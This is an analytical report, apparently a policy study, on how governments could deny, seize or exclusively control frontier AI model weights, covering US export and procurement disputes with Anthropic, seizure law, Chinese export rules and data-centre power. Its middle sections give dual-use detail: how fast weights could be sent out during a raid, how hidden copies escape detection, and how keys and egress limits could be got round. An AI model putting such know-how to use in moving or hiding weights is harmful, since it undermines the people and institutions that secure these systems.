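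In the Cairo Review's terms, the US government had gained more visibility and begun to give conditional permission. Anthropic says the commitments build partly on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the order itself. The published terms did not give the government a copy of the weights or the right to run the models however it liked.

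The suspension was also narrower than full denial, since it stopped Anthropic from selling the models but left its American employees able to use them.

### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

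Export controls fit AI models poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his order covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights or the code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulations also do not treat showing a foreigner compiled software as an export, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. This weakens the argument officials could make that access is an export because a foreign lab can train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

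Giving a foreigner the weights themselves probably would count as an export. The United States therefore has a stronger case under export law against a developer that tries to move its weights abroad, the scenario Redwood Research worries about, than against one that is serving customers.

Members of Congress questioned the order too. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the consultation and notice procedure the statute requires. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

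Anthropic had good reasons to obey first and argue afterwards. A wilful breach of the export-control statute is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Congress has also exempted most decisions under that statute from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. Even if Anthropic's lawyers had expected to win, its executives would have risked prison by disobeying while they waited for a ruling.

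### The Pentagon's two threats

The dispute with the Pentagon had begun in autumn 2025 over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5pm on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel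 it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes the second option as a way for the government to "effectively commandeer Claude".

Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both indispensable and a likely saboteur. Amodei gave in to neither threat, and Hegseth chose to blacklist the company. When President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic's products, he warned the company of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while they switched. But on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

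The Pentagon was already running the model it was arguing with Anthropic about. Lin found it undisputed that once Anthropic had supplied a model for the department's systems, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. In practice the department had almost as much control over that version of Claude as if it had seized it. But it still depended on Anthropic for a replacement, because only Anthropic could train a new Claude model. The appeals court that later sided with Hegseth cited this dependence as a reason to take the risk seriously, since the military could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

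### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the two courts that reviewed them reached opposite results. One law, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under that law. She ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. As MeriTalk noted, she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

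Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The court ruled under a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk, which includes the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person's motive does not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be labelled a threat to national security.

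On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, and the department has moved its work to other models. If Anthropic wins, it could compete for that work again, but the Pentagon would not have to buy anything from it.

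Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile puts its lost business at billions of dollars. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. American courts can stop the government, but a developer may have to withstand many months of losses before they do.

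### Why a president could not simply take the company

The main legal obstacle to a takeover is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April that year, during the Korean War and a few hours before a steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

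Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Later judges have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. *Youngstown* is still good law, and a president who sent marshals into Anthropic's offices on his own authority as commander-in-chief would have much the same problem.

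But Truman held the mills for eight weeks before he lost. A court can return a steel mill to its owner, but federal agents who held a developer's servers and encryption keys for that long could copy the weights, and a judge who ordered them to return everything would struggle to confirm that no copy remained. A judge might freeze such a seizure within hours, although the first judge the steel companies asked in 1952 declined to do so. *Youngstown* therefore protects a developer against a lasting takeover better than against the copying of its weights.

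A president with a statute behind him would be in a stronger position. Congress has passed several that could matter here, though one has lapsed:

| Law | What it allows | Status | Difficulty for an AI seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act 1950, Title II | Requisition of equipment, materials and facilities for defence | Lapsed in 1953 | No longer usable |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting defence orders first; allocating materials, services and facilities | Temporary; Congress has to keep renewing it | Directs what a company does without taking it over |
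| Selective Service Act 1948, section 18 | Compulsory orders for military goods; taking over a plant that refuses | In force | Written for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for military use |
| Industrial mobilisation law, dating from 1916 | Taking over a plant that refuses compulsory orders | In force | Only in war or when war is imminent; written for factories |
| Communications Act 1934, section 706 | Closing, using or controlling wire communication facilities | In force | Needs a proclamation of war or the threat of war; may reach network links but not the computers |

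Hegseth's threat would have rested on Title I of the Defense Production Act. Title II, which let the government condemn property, is no longer in force. Even when it was, in 1952, Truman's lawyers dismissed its condemnation procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

Title I lets the government require a supplier to fill its orders first, but it is far from clear that it also lets the government change the supplier's terms. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic would have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were such terms. It could also have argued that a version of Claude trained without certain refusals was a product it did not make. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying an order is a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. Anthropic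 could easily pay the fine, but the risk of prison might have deterred Amodei. The power to allocate facilities may be more useful to the government, since an official could argue that it covers time on a data centre's accelerators.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act comes closest to letting the president seize a developer. He could order a model for the armed forces and, if the company refused, take possession of its facility and run it. The government would have to persuade a court that model weights are an article or a material. It would also have to place the order and wait for a refusal, which would warn the company. The 1916 law works similarly, and a court would have to decide whether fighting without a declaration of war brings it into force. Both laws would put officials in charge of a building, but neither sets out how they would get the encryption keys or retain the engineers.

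### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even if the taking is lawful and temporary. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay a mine's owners a little over $2,000 for losses incurred while it controlled the mine during the Second World War. The rule seldom prevents a seizure, because owners normally have to sue for the money afterwards.

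Compensation for a leading developer would be much higher. At Anthropic's June valuation of almost $1 trillion, it would roughly equal a year of US defence spending. A government that wanted only the weights might pay much less. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade secrets are usually the only form of intellectual property that protects weights, and that the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984. Publishing a secret destroys it, which one appeals judge regarded as a complete taking. If officials copied the weights but kept them secret, the company would still have a secret to sell. A court would then probably consider how much value the company had lost and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the outcome is very hard to predict.

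Musser also notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. Officials would surely rely on that exception if they believed a model was about to enable a catastrophic attack. The cheapest option under American law may therefore be to quietly copy the model and leave the company in business. Chinese officers could do the same with a secret data demand.

### When a company obeys, and when it might not

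The government found it much easier to make Anthropic withdraw models than to make it supply them. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of Lutnick's order, but Hegseth's demand that the company supply a model on new terms failed.

Neither case involved a developer that defied a binding order. In February Amodei refused to sign a contract, which he was free to do. In June the company obeyed an order that it called a misunderstanding, and it had good reason to expect that it would lose little by doing so. It kept its weights, machines and staff, and lost 19 days of sales of two new models. A company ordered to hand over its weights or close permanently would have much more to lose by obeying.

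If Anthropic had left the models running, Commerce would probably have turned next to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also offered Fable 5. Those companies have far more to lose than one product, so they would presumably have complied. Prosecutors could then have charged Anthropic's executives. A raid would have come late in that sequence, giving anyone who wanted to move a copy of the weights days to do it.

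American law did not delay the June order, because the models were offline before any judge or member of Congress could respond. A state with fewer legal limits could expect to act at least as fast. Beijing, for example, could probably make a Chinese developer switch off a service just as quickly, as long as the machines were in China. Legal limits matter more when a government wants to take property and keep it, and those limits are much weaker in China.

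Legal limits can also make companies easier to control. Anthropic could comply, expecting officials to negotiate, courts to hear other disputes and the government to owe compensation for anything it took. A Chinese founder can be less confident of any of this. If he thought a first order to suspend a model would lead to a demand to hand over the company, he would have more reason to hide a copy of the weights abroad beforehand, although he would risk far more if officials found out.

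Fable 5 became completely unavailable partly because its weights had never left the machines of Anthropic and its cloud partners. An order like Lutnick's would have much less effect on a model whose weights DeepSeek or Moonshot had already published.

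## Whether taking the machines means taking the weights

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that training adjusts) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can move that in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. During a raid, someone could therefore send a complete copy out of the building before the police reached the machines.

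Developers often train a model at two bytes per parameter, then round each parameter to one byte or half a byte to make the model cheaper to run. Rounding shrinks the file and usually reduces accuracy slightly.

| Parameters | Bytes each | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
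| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 2 trillion | 2 | 4 terabytes | 53 minutes | 8 hours 53 minutes |

Real transfers rarely use a link's full capacity, so these times are best cases. An unfinished model is also larger than a finished one, because the training software keeps several extra numbers for every parameter. One common method stores about 14 bytes per parameter in total, so a trillion-parameter model would take up about 14 terabytes and take about three hours to transfer. A state would want the extra numbers to resume an interrupted training run, but it could run or adjust a finished model without them.

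Some developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice a thief or a disloyal engineer. Such a limit is much less useful to a state that distrusts the company's managers, because the managers set it and can raise it.

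### Why nobody can prove that a copy is the last one

A state has exclusive control of a model only if no other working copy exists, and a popular model has many copies. A company that serves customers from several regions keeps a copy of the weights in each region. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude Fable 5 through their clouds, and the Pentagon ran its own version of Claude, which Anthropic could not access. There will also be backups, and nobody can be sure that a list of copies is complete.

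Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves it. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to measure. Any trace of the copying is in network records, most of which the company itself keeps.

A search that finds no hidden copy of the weights is only modest reassurance that none exists. Suppose investigators think there is a 30 per cent chance that someone kept a copy, and that their search would find it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. If they started with the same 30 per cent suspicion of a hidden hall of accelerators, which a search might find 99 times in 100, finding nothing would lower the chance to below half of one per cent.

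Even if a government seized every copy of the weights that a developer had made, a foreign intelligence service could have a stolen copy without the government knowing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

A hidden copy of the weights does nothing until someone runs it, which takes accelerators. If the owner sold access to it, customers and rivals would probably recognise the model before long. But there is no outward sign of a copy that is only stored, and the owner can wait to use it.

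### What encryption protects, and when

A state that finds the disk holding the weights may still be unable to read it without the key, because developers normally encrypt stored weights. A widely used encryption standard, AES-256, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all, so no state can expect to guess the right one.

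To run the model, a server must obtain the key, decrypt the file and load the weights into working memory. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eight of them, each holding part of the weights. Accelerators ordinarily calculate on unencrypted numbers, so the weights stay readable in memory while the service is running. When the power goes off, that memory loses its contents and only the encrypted file remains.

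Data is also exposed as it passes between the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between chips, mainly to let outsiders check how a developer has connected them. The paper notes that encrypted links could also protect weights and training data from unauthorised access.

### Who holds the keys

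A state that seizes encrypted weights needs the keys to read them. A careful company keeps its master key apart from the encrypted files, in a specialised device or service that unlocks the working keys for approved machines without revealing the master key. That device may be in another building or country, so police who take every disk in a storage hall may still be unable to read the weights.

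A developer that rents its machines may let the cloud company manage the master key. The state can then serve its order on the cloud company instead, which has many other customers to think about and little reason to fight. If the developer manages the key itself, only its own staff can unlock the weights. It may also require two or more of them to approve each use, so that threatening one engineer is not enough. Chinese police can demand technical help from anyone in China who has access to a key, but that power is useless if everyone with access is abroad.

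A missing key may turn up later, but once every copy has been erased, the encrypted data can't be recovered, because no one can practically work out the key from the data. Companies rely on this when they retire old disks. A state that wanted the model could therefore carry out a successful raid and still be unable to run it.

A company that destroyed its keys would lose the model too, unless it had another copy. Leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on developing models, so their managers have a strong reason to keep spare keys in case of accidents, and the police can look for those spares. A manager who destroyed the last key during a raid would also risk prison. Some might do it anyway if they thought the state would use the model for something terrible, but a government would be wrong to assume that every company is ready to destroy its own work.

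### Confidential computing

Weights in memory are also a concern for ordinary cloud customers, because whoever operates a server can, in principle, read the data it is processing. Chipmakers developed confidential computing to address this. The processor creates a protected area that the server's operator cannot read, and encrypts data that leaves it. Nvidia has offered the feature on data-centre accelerators since the H100.

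Before sending the weights to a server, the developer requests an attestation from the server's chips. This is a report of what software the server is running and whether the protection is switched on, signed with a key built into the chip at the factory. The developer's key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature and the contents are both correct. If someone has changed the software to copy the weights, the report should fail this check and the server should not get the key.

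In theory, then, police could hold a running server and still be unable to read the model on it. But research since 2025 has shown that people who physically possess a machine can sometimes defeat these protections, and O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering by states among the unsolved problems. Confidential computing is a better defence against a curious technician at a cloud company than against a government with a laboratory and plenty of time. It does not protect the model if an employee who is entitled to release the key agrees to do so.

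The same techniques could one day lock the hardware itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would work only with a valid cryptographic licence. A state that seized a data centre full of them might need a manufacturer or government abroad to renew the licences. These chips are only a proposal for now, and the Chinese government would have an obvious reason not to buy them.

### Four possible results of a raid

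Suppose a state has taken all the machines at a developer's known sites, including the encrypted disks, and has enough accelerators of its own to run the model. The result depends on whether it also obtained the keys and whether another working copy survives elsewhere.

| Keys | Other working copies | Denial | Capture | Exclusive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the state cannot prove it |
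| Obtained | At least one | Only while the developer lacks the copy or the compute to run it | Yes | No |
| Not obtained | None | Yes | No | No: nobody can use the model |
| Not obtained | At least one | Only while the developer lacks the copy or the compute to run it | No | No: someone else may have it instead |

A state that seizes encrypted weights needs the decryption keys to use the model. It does not need them if it only wants to switch the model off, and can concentrate instead on other copies and on the compute that could run them.

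The state does worst if it seizes the disks without the encryption keys and a copy of the weights survives elsewhere. It then can't read the disks, and the raid may have helped give the company, or whoever has the copy, sole control of a working model.

Officials would find out fairly quickly whether they had the keys to decrypt the weights, because the file would not open without them, but they might never find out whether another copy existed elsewhere. A government running the model in its own data centre would therefore not know whether it had exclusive control, and would have to plan as though it did not.

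A secret data demand leaves the company with its copy, so it does not give the state exclusive control. A military that wants to use a good model and does not mind if others use it too would still do better with such a demand than with most raids.

### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to open-weight models, which several leading Chinese developers publish. Any state can download the weights of these models, which cannot be recalled once published. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had put the weights of GLM-5.3 online by late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

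American politicians who want Chinese models out of American companies have been studying the same problem. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month joint investigation, which included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees compared the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend US$5 billion to remove from American networks, and they expect the models to be harder to remove. A user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin, and replacing it can take months.

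The committees want Americans to buy American models, so their account of the dangers is hardly neutral, but their point about tracing copies does not depend on their politics. Chinese officials would face the same problem if they decided that a published model was too dangerous. They could take down the official download page and arrest the developer's managers, but the copies in São Paulo and San Francisco would still work.

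People who have those copies could also remove any safeguards in them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's most cyber-capable model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also says that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was using downloaded weights, a raid on DeepSeek at the time would not have interrupted the break-ins.

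At a company that publishes its models, a state could still seize:

- models that the company has not released
- the training code and the records of past experiments
- the training data
- the machines, and whatever cooperation it can get from the staff, whose unwritten know-how is not on any disk

Unreleased models are worth more to the state the further ahead they are of published ones. If a lab publishes each model within weeks of finishing it, a raid gives the state a few weeks' lead. If the lab keeps its best model private for a year, the state has much more to gain and much longer to act. Once a model is published, a government can no longer prevent it from spreading, so a government that wants exclusive control needs to know about releases in advance.

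### Beijing's proposed export controls

In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. The limits under discussion extended to models the companies had not yet released, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

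The government's proposal of 16 October was milder. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft list item by item, explains that a large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests:

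1. Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ranking test could apply to a small but very good model, and a company might not know in advance whether its model was covered, because the draft does not name the rankings that count. The draft would ban outright the export of models that are trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and offered as a service. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

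The ministry distinguishes between using a model and moving it. Its spokesperson told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology passes from inside China to outside. Foreign customers could therefore keep using even a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the weights would not move. Installing the same model on servers abroad would count as an export. A company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk there easier to control.

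The United States had taken a different position in June, when Lutnick's letter to Anthropic treated access itself as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called that position novel. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China's approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in the country while selling access overseas, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

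If the rules work as intended, they would also help a state that later wanted to seize a model, because a developer that serves the world from data centres in China keeps its weights, and perhaps its keys, where Chinese police can get at them. But the draft puts few limits on public releases, which create the copies that police would find hardest to seize. It exempts technology that is already public, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that future open-source releases could get licences automatically. Beijing is evidently willing to give up exclusive control of many good models in return for foreign users, though officials could stop granting the licences automatically in a crisis.

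The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, license them for use there, or let a foreign party take control of the company that owns them. This also applies to transfers that had begun but not finished by that date. MOFCOM asks for the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value.

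Registration is not a licence, and so far it has not delayed any company for long. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV saying companies can carry on selling "as usual". According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the same account had announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered their open releases and overseas licences. That was six days after the rule took effect.

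If a government raided a developer, the register would help it find only the copies of the weights that companies had chosen to declare, which are the ones least likely to surprise it. A licensing rule would not make the weights technically harder to send, so officials would have to rely on the threat of punishment to stop anyone from sending them.

EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that researchers at major Chinese labs have been asking whether the controls apply when they train or run a model on foreign-owned servers abroad. If they do not, Chinese developers could lawfully keep working copies of their models in data centres that Chinese police cannot enter.

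## Whether cutting power and closing sites would stop a developer

A state that can't find every copy of the weights can try to take away the computing power needed to run them, by closing buildings or cutting their electricity. This works well against training and against a service with millions of users, but much less well against a small group running a trained model.

### From the power line to the chips

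A large data centre usually takes its electricity from a high-voltage line. Transformers in a substation beside the site lower the voltage, and equipment inside the halls lowers it again for the servers. The cooling system needs power too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a site run by a company such as Google or Amazon draws up to 1.2 times as much power as its computers alone.

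Most data centres have batteries that take over when the grid fails. The batteries last only a few minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators commonly have fuel for a day or two. Some operators give their training halls little or no backup, because the software saves its progress regularly and can resume from the last save.

A power cut on its own is a poor way to surprise a developer that has full backup. The servers may keep running after an official cuts the supply at the substation. The developer's staff will know within seconds that something is wrong, and they can send files out of the building while the generators run.

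Cutting the power would still stop a very large site fairly soon. The computers in the biggest AI data centre can draw about 1,037 megawatts, or about 1,240 with cooling. A diesel generator produces roughly four kilowatt-hours per litre, so running the whole site on diesel would burn about 300,000 litres an hour, enough to fill eight to ten road tankers. Police could stop fuel deliveries by closing the road.

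On-site power plants make a developer less dependent on the grid. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all of their own electricity. Cutting the public supply would not shut down such a site. But a gas plant of that size depends on a pipeline, which a state could close, and the plant is at least as easy to find as the data centre.

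Police who are already inside a data centre can switch the machines off, even if the site has backup generators. Cutting the power is most useful to a state that wants to avoid a confrontation or act against many sites at once. China has an advantage because the state owns its main grid company. In the United States, private companies supply most electricity customers, so the government would need a legal order or a utility willing to help.

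### How much is in one place

A few sites hold a large share of the leading developers' computing power. New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, is a 1,037-megawatt site. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

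Aigazine's *Google leads with 927 MW as Amazon-backed Anthropic claims second* summarised Epoch AI's estimates for July 2025, which attributed 819 megawatts at large American sites to Anthropic. The company's project with Amazon accounted for 478 megawatts, or 58 per cent. The summary leaves out smaller and foreign sites, so the project's true share of Anthropic's capacity was probably lower. Anthropic has since added other sites, including Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic.

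Closing New Carlisle would badly damage Anthropic's ability to train and serve models, and the company couldn't build a replacement within weeks. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Anthropic would have to rent computing power instead. In December 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the world's total computing power at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, the Nvidia accelerator that analysts use as a unit. The largest single sites then had about 300,000 each, less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the rest was already in use, however, and a cloud company would be wary of renting to a customer whose main site the government had just closed.

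Sites are also growing. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If developers concentrate more of their work in a few very large campuses, a state will need to close fewer buildings to stop them. But a list of large sites would miss much of the world's AI computing power. The 86 sites Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44 per cent of it.

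### One server or a hundred thousand chips

One server about as big as a large suitcase can run a trillion-parameter model. A standard server has eight accelerators, and eight of Nvidia's H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the conversations in progress. At half a byte per parameter, 628 gigabytes are left.

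A single server with eight accelerators can't serve many people, though. If each server could handle a hundred conversations at a time, a company with a million simultaneous users would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 accelerators, and sites with enough power to run them.

Training is even less feasible. A model of this size takes up about 14 terabytes during training, so a hundred H200s would be needed just to hold it. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. An H100 or H200 can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and real training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. The table applies this lower rate to a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, and to one of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists.

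| Accelerators | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 760 | 10 years | 52 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 5 months |

Newer chips are faster and would shorten all of these times, but developers also keep attempting larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if the trend held, the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

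Without a large site, a small group with a surviving copy of the weights could still use the finished model, but it couldn't train a successor or win back the company's customers. Running the model is cheap. *Orion-100B*, a post by Macrocosmos, a company that trains models over the internet, puts the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at about $50 an hour, or some $440,000 a year. For that, the group could have the model write software, analyse documents or look for security flaws all day. It could also adjust the model for particular tasks, since some methods of doing so change only a small number of extra weights.

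If a developer can still run its model on one server in a rented room, whether the state has stopped it depends on why the state acted. The server hardly matters if officials wanted to end the company's business. But if they were afraid of what the model could do, it is still a serious problem, because a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could use it to break into a bank, though it couldn't attack as many banks at once.

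### Where Chinese developers compute

China's largest AI sites are much smaller than America's. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that Huawei's campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, had 170 megawatts of power and the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, 7 per cent of that of America's Colossus 2. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023 and had the first building running in June 2025, so a Chinese developer that lost a site like this might wait more than a year and a half for a new one.

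Alibaba has a large site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips there, a slower design made for the Chinese market. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. All of these machines are on land that Beijing controls, and its officials could cut off their electricity.

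Chinese developers have good reasons to rent machines abroad, and Beijing can't send police into a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western ones when they can get them. American export controls stop most of the best Western chips from entering China. Until recently, a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting the same chips in a third country and using them over the internet.

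The US government moved to close this route with a rule that has applied since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence or face possible export restrictions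 later.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. A data centre operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the machines between buildings, because the rule adds together sites that share work over a network. As the table above shows, 760 accelerators would need ten years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it is impractical to train a leading model on rented machines at one site without a licence. But the same accelerators would fill 95 servers, each able to run a finished trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter.

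The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. If Washington enforces all this, Chinese developers will have to do more of their training in China. American officials want to hold back China's AI industry, but enforcement would also put more of its computing within reach of the Chinese police.

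### How China shut down bitcoin mining

The closest recent precedent for cutting power to AI developers is from 2021, when China used its control of the grid to close its bitcoin mining industry. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Miners who make more guesses each second have better odds. They can earn money almost anywhere with electricity, and for years most mining took place in China.

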